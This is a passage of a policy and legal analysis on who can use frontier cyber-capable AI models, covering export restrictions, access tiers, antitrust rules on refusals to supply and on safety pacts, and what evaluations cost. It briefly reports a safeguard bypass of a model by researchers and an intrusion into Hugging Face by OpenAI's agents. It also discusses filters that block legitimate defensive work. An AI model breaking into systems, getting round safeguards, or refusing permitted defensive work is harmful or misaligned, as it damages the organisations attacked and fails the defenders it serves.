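OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which it expanded on August 10. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests.

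| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | Incident response, study of malicious software, checking of flaws | Identity check; decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Proof of experience and background checks; 75 users at most; two weeks or longer |
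| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | The highest-risk authorised testing | Review with the US government; 25 users at most; no target date |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, incident response | Identity check, monitoring and legal attestations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations doing advanced research | Developing and testing attacks with authorisation | The same checks, with a separate request |

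A specialist admitted to a program can still get little more than an ordinary customer. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests that could be used for attack or defence. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test around the requests its models were most likely to refuse, so the results are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with routine defence. But they show that a rule requiring "access" would need to specify which safeguards to remove.

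OpenAI has also given Daybreak members new models early. They got GPT-6 Astra on September 3, before subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet, a program for open-source maintainers that more than 30 projects have joined, including Python, Go and cURL. The product-news site TestingCatalog reports that maintainers receive subscriptions and usage credits, and that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches before the maintainers see them. Because many maintainers are volunteers, that help matters as much as the model.

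The October tiers closed much of the gap for individuals and small organisations, but the highest levels remain hard to reach. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, have two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. Anthropic counts interbank payment systems among the targets for Specialized Access, so it would review a foreign central bank's application to test its own system together with the US government.

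### What the June executive order promises

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, hours after Anthropic announced the Glasswing expansion. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance on cyber defence. One aim was to "facilitate access" to security tools for government bodies at every level and for operators of critical infrastructure, including small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas. The tools include "covered frontier models" only "where appropriate". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

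These provisions bind officials but leave developers free to refuse. The order does not require any company to give anyone access, and it neither sets a price nor pays for hospitals' use. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A rural hospital may benefit more from another provision, under which the Treasury forms a clearinghouse with companies that volunteer, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. The hospital can benefit from that work without running a model.

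Developers can also join a voluntary framework, under which they give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners and work with the government to choose those partners. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that earlier versions allowed 90 days and calls the cut the most significant change. Accounts that give a longer period than 30 days describe a draft. The rest of the text changed little, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the order nearly identical to the draft that Politico published on May 22.

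The change matters because the wait shortens defenders' head start. If followers need four to seven months to catch up after the leader finishes, a 30-day wait uses up a seventh to a quarter of that time, and a 90-day wait would have used up two-fifths to three-quarters.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Defenders who hope to become trusted partners therefore can't see how the government would choose them.

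### How the government restricted access

On June 12, ten days after the order, a government export directive cut defenders off from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong filters for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to vetted partners. The directive barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using either one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific reason. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

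Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the suspension took a strong tool from defenders while attackers could still find those flaws with other models.

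According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of American defenders and infrastructure providers on June 26, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

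OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. On June 26 it gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls these steps licensing without a statute, and warns that an administration could reward its friends by choosing them as trusted partners. Dean Ball, a policy writer who previously worked on the administration's AI strategy as a White House staffer, takes a similar view. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that officials themselves did not know what a developer had to do to win approval, and that the defensive benefits of frontier AI depend on distributing it broadly. Both accept that the concern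 about misuse was real. But a hospital or software company planning its defences around a restricted model had no published rule for when it might lose access.

### Hugging Face and the blocked investigation

Hugging Face already had access to the models it tried to use in July to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The log triggered the safeguards because it contained the attacker's commands, and the same text can come from an intruder or from someone investigating an attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

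Such refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this margin makes disguised attacks harder, and it gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can also block legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders face high refusal rates across frontier models, so Hugging Face was not an isolated case.

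The team ran GLM-5.2 itself and took hours to finish an analysis that would usually take days. The attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, never left the company. Even with a verified account, Hugging Face would have had to send that material to another company's servers. Anthropic also normally requires members of its program to let it retain their data, although some organisations are exempt.

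The programmer Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company, which used a Chinese model in its defence. Hugging Face said the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own vetted and ready before an attack. That is good advice for a company that works with AI models every day, but a rural hospital may have neither the hardware to run GLM-5.2 nor anyone to set it up.

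### Vance's demand

In September Vice President JD Vance made a similar complaint on the *All-In* podcast, saying that companies desperate for defences against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models were "being denied access". He demanded that the developers "give them those tools", as quoted in NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*.

He had a point about direct use, which still required a place in a restricted program. But Anthropic's Enterprise customers had been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 since August 21. The government also shared responsibility for the shortage, because it had forced the June suspension and was working with Anthropic on which organisations to admit next.

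Vance was not proposing a law. In the same remarks he told developers not to ask the government for regulation, and on September 29 he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. In August, Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, had already urged the White House to let defenders use the most capable models.

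Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026), a conservative opinion piece that took up Vance's criticism, argued that the law should never make a company give competitors the tools to defeat or exploit its own products. This is a reasonable objection to supplying rivals, though Anthropic had voluntarily admitted Google to Glasswing. It applies much less to hospitals and water companies, which will not sell competing models.

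No bill appears to make Vance's demand a legal duty. Lawyers' summaries of the FRONTIER Act list no such duty among its main provisions. The Center for American Progress calls it and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to govern frontier risks, and describes no right of access in either. These summaries could omit a narrow clause on defenders, but neither bill's supporters seem to be promoting one.

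### What a duty to supply defenders would need

A workable duty would first define who is eligible, and it could require more proof for riskier access. Anyone who controls a piece of code could use a scanner that returns only flaws and fixes, since the user can't direct the model at somebody else's system. Direct use of the model would require an identity check and secure accounts, and use of a model with most refusals removed would require a record of authorised testing. A single standard for all three would either exclude small hospitals or admit criminals posing as legitimate companies. The rule would also need to cover individual maintainers and safety auditors, who may need strong models to test other models.

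If the developer applies these standards, applicants lobby it, as they did for access to Mythos. Letting the government choose invites the favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also judge applications. It could not overrule an export control, though. The law would therefore have to excuse a developer that withheld a model from foreign defenders because the government had forbidden it to supply them.

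The duty should begin when the developer first gives a model to outside partners. Maintainers of widely used software should be among the first to get access because their repairs reach the most people. Victims of an attack need a faster route. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for an administrative process, but the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hospitals and utilities would need approval in advance, and those that had never applied would need an emergency contact.

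The law would have to limit the price, or a developer could comply by quoting a figure no small utility can pay. The rate that other business customers pay is a natural ceiling, and it would avoid making the developer subsidise everyone. Public money could help those who can't afford that rate. The June order does much less than this, requiring only that budget officials check whether existing grants could support applicants developing AI tools for finding flaws. Any subsidy should also pay for people to make the repairs, or hospitals will end up with long lists of flaws and too few technicians to fix them. Whether a developer breaches competition law by favouring some customers is a separate question.

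Liability is harder, because a developer can currently protect itself by refusing a customer it doubts. If the law removes that choice, it should also protect a developer that checked the customer, monitored for misuse and acted promptly on any it found. The customer would be liable for attacks from its account and for careless security. Anthropic and OpenAI already collect much of the evidence such a rule would need, through identity checks, monitoring and signed undertakings. But OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards can also cause harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour their users did not intend. If a hospital gave such a model a lawful task and the model broke into someone else's network, the hospital should not be liable for all the damage.

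Applicants also need a way to challenge a refusal. Today a defender whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A legal duty to provide access would need to include written reasons for refusals and an outside reviewer who could decide within days. The reviewer would have to see some evidence in confidence, because telling applicants exactly how a developer spots suspicious accounts would help impostors avoid detection. During the review, the applicant could use a lower tier, as Anthropic already allows for those waiting on a higher one.

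An appeal against the developer would not have helped the defenders who lost access to Mythos 5 in June, because the government had ordered the restriction. They would have needed a court that could review the government's order, which the Center for American Progress wants Congress to provide.

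## When competition law compels or forbids sharing

A company that a frontier developer has turned away must rely on general competition law, which leaves most businesses free to choose their customers. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), and European courts start from a similar principle. Both systems make narrow exceptions for firms with great market power. A developer that cooperates too closely with its competitors can also break competition law.

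### American law on refusals to deal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out rivals. Refusing to deal with a rival rarely violates it. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the joint ticket and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales without a good business reason, apparently to weaken its rival.

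The court limited that exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about the poor access Verizon gave rival telephone companies to its local network. Verizon dealt with those rivals only because a statute forced it to, and it did not sell the service to the public. The court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It urged caution because forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing, judges are badly placed to set prices and terms, and negotiations between competitors can lead to collusion.

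Some lower courts also recognise a duty to share an "essential facility", such as a railway bridge that every line into a city must use. The usual test comes from *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court decision. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that it had never recognised the doctrine, and declined to adopt or reject it. The table applies the four parts of the *MCI* test, and the *Aspen Skiing* exception, to a frontier model.

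| What the claimant must prove | How a claim over a frontier model would fare |
|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Badly, because several companies sell models at or near the frontier |
| Competitors cannot reasonably duplicate it | Badly while followers catch up within months, though at great expense |
| The monopolist denied a competitor its use | Well for weights; for served access, only if the developer refused the claimant or set impossible terms |
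| The monopolist could feasibly provide it | Well for served access, which developers already sell; less well for weights, which nobody can recall |
| *Aspen Skiing*: the monopolist ended a voluntary, profitable arrangement without a good business reason | Badly for current weights, which closed developers do not normally license to rivals; possibly well for a customer whose served access the developer cut off |

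Courts still recognise the exception. A&O Shearman (2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, a federal appeals court revived two class actions over dental aligners that a trial judge had decided for the defendant. The court also clarified how the burden of proof shifts in a refusal-to-deal case. California has also enacted a ban on monopolisation, which will allow separate enforcement from 2027, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Neither development removes the need to prove market power.

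### European law and the open platform

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The leading case on refusal to supply is *Bronner* (1998), in which the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the smaller publisher would have to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from it, that the larger publisher had no objective justification for refusing, and that the network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

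The court required the claimant to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to the owner's. It was not enough that a small newspaper could not afford to build one. Under the same test, a start-up that could not afford a frontier training run would have to show that the run would be uneconomic even for a company with as many customers as the market leader.

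In *Microsoft* (2007), an EU court upheld an order requiring Microsoft to disclose the information that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft's refusal to share it only had to put effective competition at risk, not eliminate every competitor. Because Microsoft claimed intellectual property rights in the information, the court also considered whether the refusal held back new products or technical development. A company that wanted a model's weights to build a new kind of medical tool would therefore have a better argument than one that wanted to sell the same chatbot more cheaply. Either company would still have to show that it could not do without those particular weights.

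The *Android Auto* judgment of 2025 matters more for served access. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for running phone apps on a car's screen, work with an Italian app for finding charging stations. The Court of Justice held that if the owner built its platform for outside companies as well as itself, refusing access can be unlawful even when access is not indispensable. This applies if the refusal harms competition and the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers. The owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible, and it may ask for a fair contribution to its costs.

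A programming interface that any paying business can use looks much like a platform built for outsiders. A dominant developer might therefore have to justify cutting off one customer, for instance by showing signs that the customer was distilling its model. The stricter *Bronner* test would still apply to weights that a developer has kept for itself. According to Legal 500, the European Commission adopted broad guidance on exclusionary abuse in the third quarter of 2026, but guidance cannot make a company dominant when it has several close competitors.

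### Whether rivals can reproduce the model

The economic case for treating frontier models as essential comes from Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. A company with more customers spreads the cost of training over more requests. If training costs $1 billion, a developer that answers 10 billion requests must recover 10 cents on each, on top of the cost of serving it, while a rival that answers 1 billion must recover a dollar.

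They add that one company can make several specialised models more cheaply than separate companies can, that the first to market gains an advantage, and that data, chips and skilled staff are scarce. Their remedy goes well beyond antitrust: regulators might have to treat the leading developers like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and disclosure, and equal access rights for customers. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier.

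The advantage of scale shrinks as the market grows. If one developer answers 100 billion requests and another answers 50 billion, a $1 billion training run costs the first one cent per request and the second two cents, and a somewhat better or cheaper service can make up that difference. Vipra and Korinek expected either a single leading producer or a small number of them. In mid-2023 they described OpenAI as the clear leader. By 2026 four other American companies were also building models near the frontier, and open-weight models were only months behind. The evidence supports their forecast of a concentrated market but not, so far, of a monopoly.

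Followers may be catching up partly because they can query the leaders' models. According to Just Security, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If these accounts are right, the leaders' models are easier to reproduce because the leaders sell access to them. Developers that stopped distillation would lengthen their lead, which would strengthen the argument that rivals cannot do without their models.

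Even a successful lawsuit would be too slow to secure access to any particular model. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won on liability in August 2024 and obtained a remedy in September 2025, and the appeals are still pending. A frontier model can fall behind newer ones in less than a year. A court could still order a developer to stop a continuing practice, such as refusing to serve any customer that competes with it.

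### The effect on a training budget

Suppose a developer is considering a training run that costs $2 billion and has a 70% chance of producing a model people will pay for. If the run succeeds and the developer doesn't share the model with rivals, it earns $2.4 billion in the first year and $1.2 billion in the second, after the cost of serving customers. Newer models then replace it. If three rivals can also use the model, competition lowers prices, and each of the four companies earns a sixth of what the developer would have earned alone. The figures are invented and ignore interest.

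| When rivals may use the result | Developer's expected profit if rivals pay nothing | Fee from each rival that lets the developer break even | What each rival earns from the model, before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $520 million | None needed | Nothing |
| After a year | –$180 million | $86 million | $200 million |
| At once | –$1.58 billion | $752 million | $600 million |

The first row is 70% of $3.6 billion, minus the $2 billion cost. With sharing after a year, a successful run earns the developer $2.4 billion before sharing and $200 million after, so its expected earnings fall to $1.82 billion, below the cost. If each rival paid a fee between $86 million and $200 million, every company would still make a profit. With immediate sharing, no fee would do this, because the developer needs $752 million from each rival and each rival can earn only $600 million.

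A judge might think it fair for each of the four companies to pay a quarter of the training cost. Each rival would then pay $500 million for immediate use, but the developer would still lose $530 million on average, because rivals would pay only for successful runs and the developer would bear the full cost of failed ones. A fee that let the developer break even would still leave it without its original profit of $520 million. To restore that profit, each rival would have to pay $333 million for access after a year, which is more than the rival would earn from the model.

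These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the run had a 90% chance of success, the developer would expect to make $340 million even if it had to share for free after a year. If followers would build equally good models within a year anyway, the developer would lose almost no sales by being forced to share then. Sharing would mainly save rivals the expense of training, and some might then stop training their own models. The concern in *Trinko* about rivals' incentives applies here as much as the concern about the owner's.

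The example describes a rival that receives the whole result, such as the weights. If the rival instead buys served access at the normal price, it pays for every request, so the developer keeps earning from it. The investment objection is then much weaker, although the developer may still lose customers to a product built on its own model.

### What Google must already share

American and European authorities have already ordered or proposed some sharing that helps AI companies, but it concerns data and connections between products. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly through exclusive distribution contracts. His September 2025 remedy requires Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on how users interact with results. Google must also sell them search results for a limited time. An AI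 company that plans to compete with Google in search can qualify.

Google asked to suspend part of the judgment during its appeal. According to Legal 500, Mehta refused on May 7, 2026, because Google had not shown imminent irreparable harm, but Google may ask again, and both sides' appeals are pending. In a separate case over advertising technology, another judge ordered Google in September 2026 to connect its systems to an open-source bidding standard and let publishers export their data, but she declined to break up the business.

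These orders can make a rival's chatbot better at finding current web pages, but they do not give the rival Google's Gemini model or the methods that produced it. Because they followed findings that Google had broken the law, they are not precedents for ordering an innocent developer to share. A court that found a frontier developer guilty of exclusionary conduct could base its own order on them, and would probably look first at data and interfaces.

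The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on designated large platforms without requiring proof of abuse. In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify what the act requires of Google, which it aimed to complete within six months. The first would give competing AI services equally effective access to the Android features that Google's own AI services use. The second concerns the anonymised data on searches, clicks and rankings that Google must offer to competing search engines on fair terms. It also covers whether AI chatbot providers qualify for that data.

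Any terms the Commission sets would apply to a phone's functions and a search engine's records. They might let a rival assistant answer a voice command on an Android phone as easily as Gemini does, but the assistant's maker would still have to supply its own model. The act's list of covered services includes operating systems, search engines, virtual assistants and cloud services, but has no separate category for AI models. Extending the act to models would probably require new legislation, or a designation that treats a chatbot as one of the listed services.

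### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor comes closer to a refusal to supply a frontier model. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers use models from several developers. SpaceX bought it in 2026. SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), makes Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. On August 28, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date.

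Some of the facts resemble *Aspen Skiing*. OpenAI had supplied Cursor voluntarily and presumably made money from it, and it still sells the same kind of access to other businesses. In *Trinko*, by contrast, Verizon had not supplied the service voluntarily or offered it to the public.

The claim would probably still fail. Cursor can use models from other developers, including its new owner's, so it would struggle to show that OpenAI has monopoly power. OpenAI could also argue that the change of ownership made its customer part of a competitor that might study or distil OpenAI's models. A court could accept that as an ordinary business reason without deciding whether distillation had happened. The long notice period also gives Cursor's users time to switch.

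Because OpenAI chose to open its interface to outside software companies, Cursor might not have to prove in Europe that access is indispensable. Cursor would still have to show that OpenAI is dominant and that the refusal harms competition. The equal access rights that Vipra and Korinek suggest would help Cursor far more, because regulation would bind the developer without a new finding of abuse each time. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to cut Cursor off, that agreement among competitors could be an illegal boycott, even though each company may usually choose its own customers.

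### Glasswing as a possible cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against competitive benefits. In April 2026 Madhavi Singh argued in *ProMarket*, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1.

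Part of her argument is that Glasswing's partners, some of which compete with one another, privately share technical data and best practices. The Justice Department has said that exchanging information can be illegal even if it never leads to price-fixing. She also argues that Glasswing excludes smaller competitors. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller browser makers could not, and CrowdStrike gained a tool that smaller security firms lacked. When the model became public, the excluded companies might be more exposed to attack. The partners' practices could also become industry standards that newcomers find hard to meet.

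The exclusion argument depends on who chose the partners, because a boycott requires an agreement. Anthropic appears to have chosen them itself, and Singh does not show that Google or CrowdStrike had any say in whether their competitors were admitted. If Anthropic alone decided, it was exercising the ordinary freedom to choose its customers. The disadvantage to outsiders also shrank as Anthropic widened access in June and October.

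The antitrust risk of sharing information depends on what the partners share. According to Legal 500, an appeals court on July 29, 2026 revived a case against Atlantic City casino hotels accused of feeding current, nonpublic room prices and occupancy data into shared pricing software. Details of a web browser flaw are much less useful for fixing prices. Glasswing would face more risk if its partners discussed product plans or release dates.

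Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. The letter could limit what the partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts, and whether they may use Mythos to improve products as well as secure them. It would not bar a later case, but it would make one less likely. The department issued such letters quickly for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Just Security objects that the letters often take months, which is too long for urgent work on a new flaw.

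### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

In his September 12 essay, Amodei called for developers to coordinate the pace of frontier AI. He wrote that the US government should mediate their talks "or at least enable" them, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies.

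The subscribers say that an agreement to slow development makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to the companies deciding together, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down alone.

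Public approval of an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement. The July statement asked the government to act, and American law generally protects such requests even when competitors make them together. The subscribers must also show a loss. Legal 500 reports that a judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search contracts had stifled innovation, because the consumers offered no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers, too, would have to show which better model they would otherwise have had. The suit may fail on these facts but still deter companies from making a real agreement.

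Current and former antitrust officials have said safety work needs no exemption. That is largely right for exchanging attack signatures, model flaws and incident reports. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

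An agreed pause directly limits what competitors produce, whereas companies that test a model together can still race to sell their own. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold as one form of cooperation, along with testing one another's models, sharing information about incidents, and pooling computing power. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a pause.

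An agreement between developers may break competition law even if its aims are good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the rule of reason considers effects on competition, and the engineers were arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers that agreed to delay a dangerous model would have to explain how their argument differed from the engineers'.

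### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information or assistance about specified AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit a model's development, training or release to reduce those risks.

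The risks include theft or distillation by China and other named adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive hacking, damage to critical infrastructure, and the loss of human ability to control or switch off a model. Autonomous self-improvement counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could lend a competitor a model for safety testing. The bill would not require such sharing, and it lacks the Manhattan Institute's condition that companies publish weights in return for protection.

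A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls on how that information was used. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an exempt agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

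The protection for agreed delays has weaker safeguards than these provisions suggest. Companies would have to tell the Justice Department beforehand about the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn of the agreement. The bill states that its protection for exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, market division or boycotts, but that sentence does not mention agreed delays. The exclusive-purpose test would still exclude an obvious cartel, but it would work less well against an agreement that reduced a real risk and also protected the participants' sales.

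Just Security's article supporting the bill was written by people who had developed an earlier proposal and whose institute advised the sponsors. It explains why agency guidance might not be enough. Guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law, as the subscribers' suit illustrates. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and have not discussed how to counter it. They could usefully exchange suspicious account details, network origins and disguised fingerprints of prompts. Agreeing to release new models only to trusted partners at first might slow distillation further, but a court could treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output.

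The agencies could begin with the simpler cases. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and, on February 23, 2026, asked for public comments on a replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another noted that agencies can amend outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

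### Objections from regulators and smaller firms

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", Mondaq reports. He worries that large developers would ask for rules that keep newcomers out, then gain permission to stop competing with each other. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have also questioned whether the exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

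Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Both he and the companies asking for the waiver have a commercial interest in the outcome. The scope of the request is also disputed. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

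The objection is weaker for exchanges about stolen accounts or software flaws, which would also help small developers. The Banks–Schiff bill would protect small developers too, but it would not entitle them to join an exchange. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. Congress could require any group that uses the exemption to admit developers that meet published security conditions. It could also require any agreement to delay to have the Justice Department's approval, a fixed end date and a public summary that omits dangerous details. A small developer could then see how long its larger competitors had agreed to wait, and challenge an agreement that outlasted the danger.

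## What safety checks cost

Whether safety rules would keep newcomers out, as Ferguson suspects, depends partly on what the checks cost. A company that says only the largest developers can afford a check may mean that it lacks money, specialists, secure computers or a laboratory, or that it cannot get the strong model the check requires. A grant would help with a lack of money, but it would not give the company access to a rival's model or a team of virologists. Money is the easiest of these obstacles to measure because several groups have published what they paid or expected others to pay.

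### Prices from question sets to expert teams

In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI testing, gathered prices for the main public tests. In the simplest tests, a model answers a fixed set of questions and a program scores the answers. In an agent test, the model uses tools such as a web browser to complete a task with many steps, so it reads and writes far more text. Some tests also involve training models, which adds chip costs.

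The best figures for the cost of people's time date from 2023, when The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimated salaries and fees under a draft of the Act. The organisation wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to show that compliance was cheap, though it says it chose assumptions that would tend to overestimate costs.

| Check | What the money buys | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | One model answering the HELM questions, which cover 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
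| Agent test | One agent attempting GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| Test that trains models | One agent entering the 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-Bench | About $5,500 |
| Test that trains models | One agent trying to reproduce the 20 research papers in PaperBench | About $9,500 |
| Documentation | Technical documents for one high-risk AI product | €20,000 to €30,000 |
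| Outside evaluation | An independent review of one large model | €101,000 to €410,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | Two specialists trying to make a model misbehave for three months | About €212,000 |

Documentation costs more than a single run of any test in the table, because staff write the documents while a computer does most of the testing. The test prices exclude pay for the people who write the tasks and read the results. Most of the prices are also for tests of general ability. PaperBench is relevant to safety, since a model that can reproduce AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous models. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs experts to design it, and its contents must be kept private.

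Human trials are harder to price, and the Coalition lists no figure for one. Testers recruit people, give some of them the model, and compare how far each group gets with a task such as planning a laboratory procedure. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, offers a rough guide because it includes 71 attempts by human experts for comparison. If each attempt took the full eight hours allowed, and each expert earned the €424,906 a year that The Future Society assumed for its best-paid specialists, the experts' time would cost about €116,000. Novices would cost less per hour, but a trial with them might need more people, a laboratory and months of supervision.

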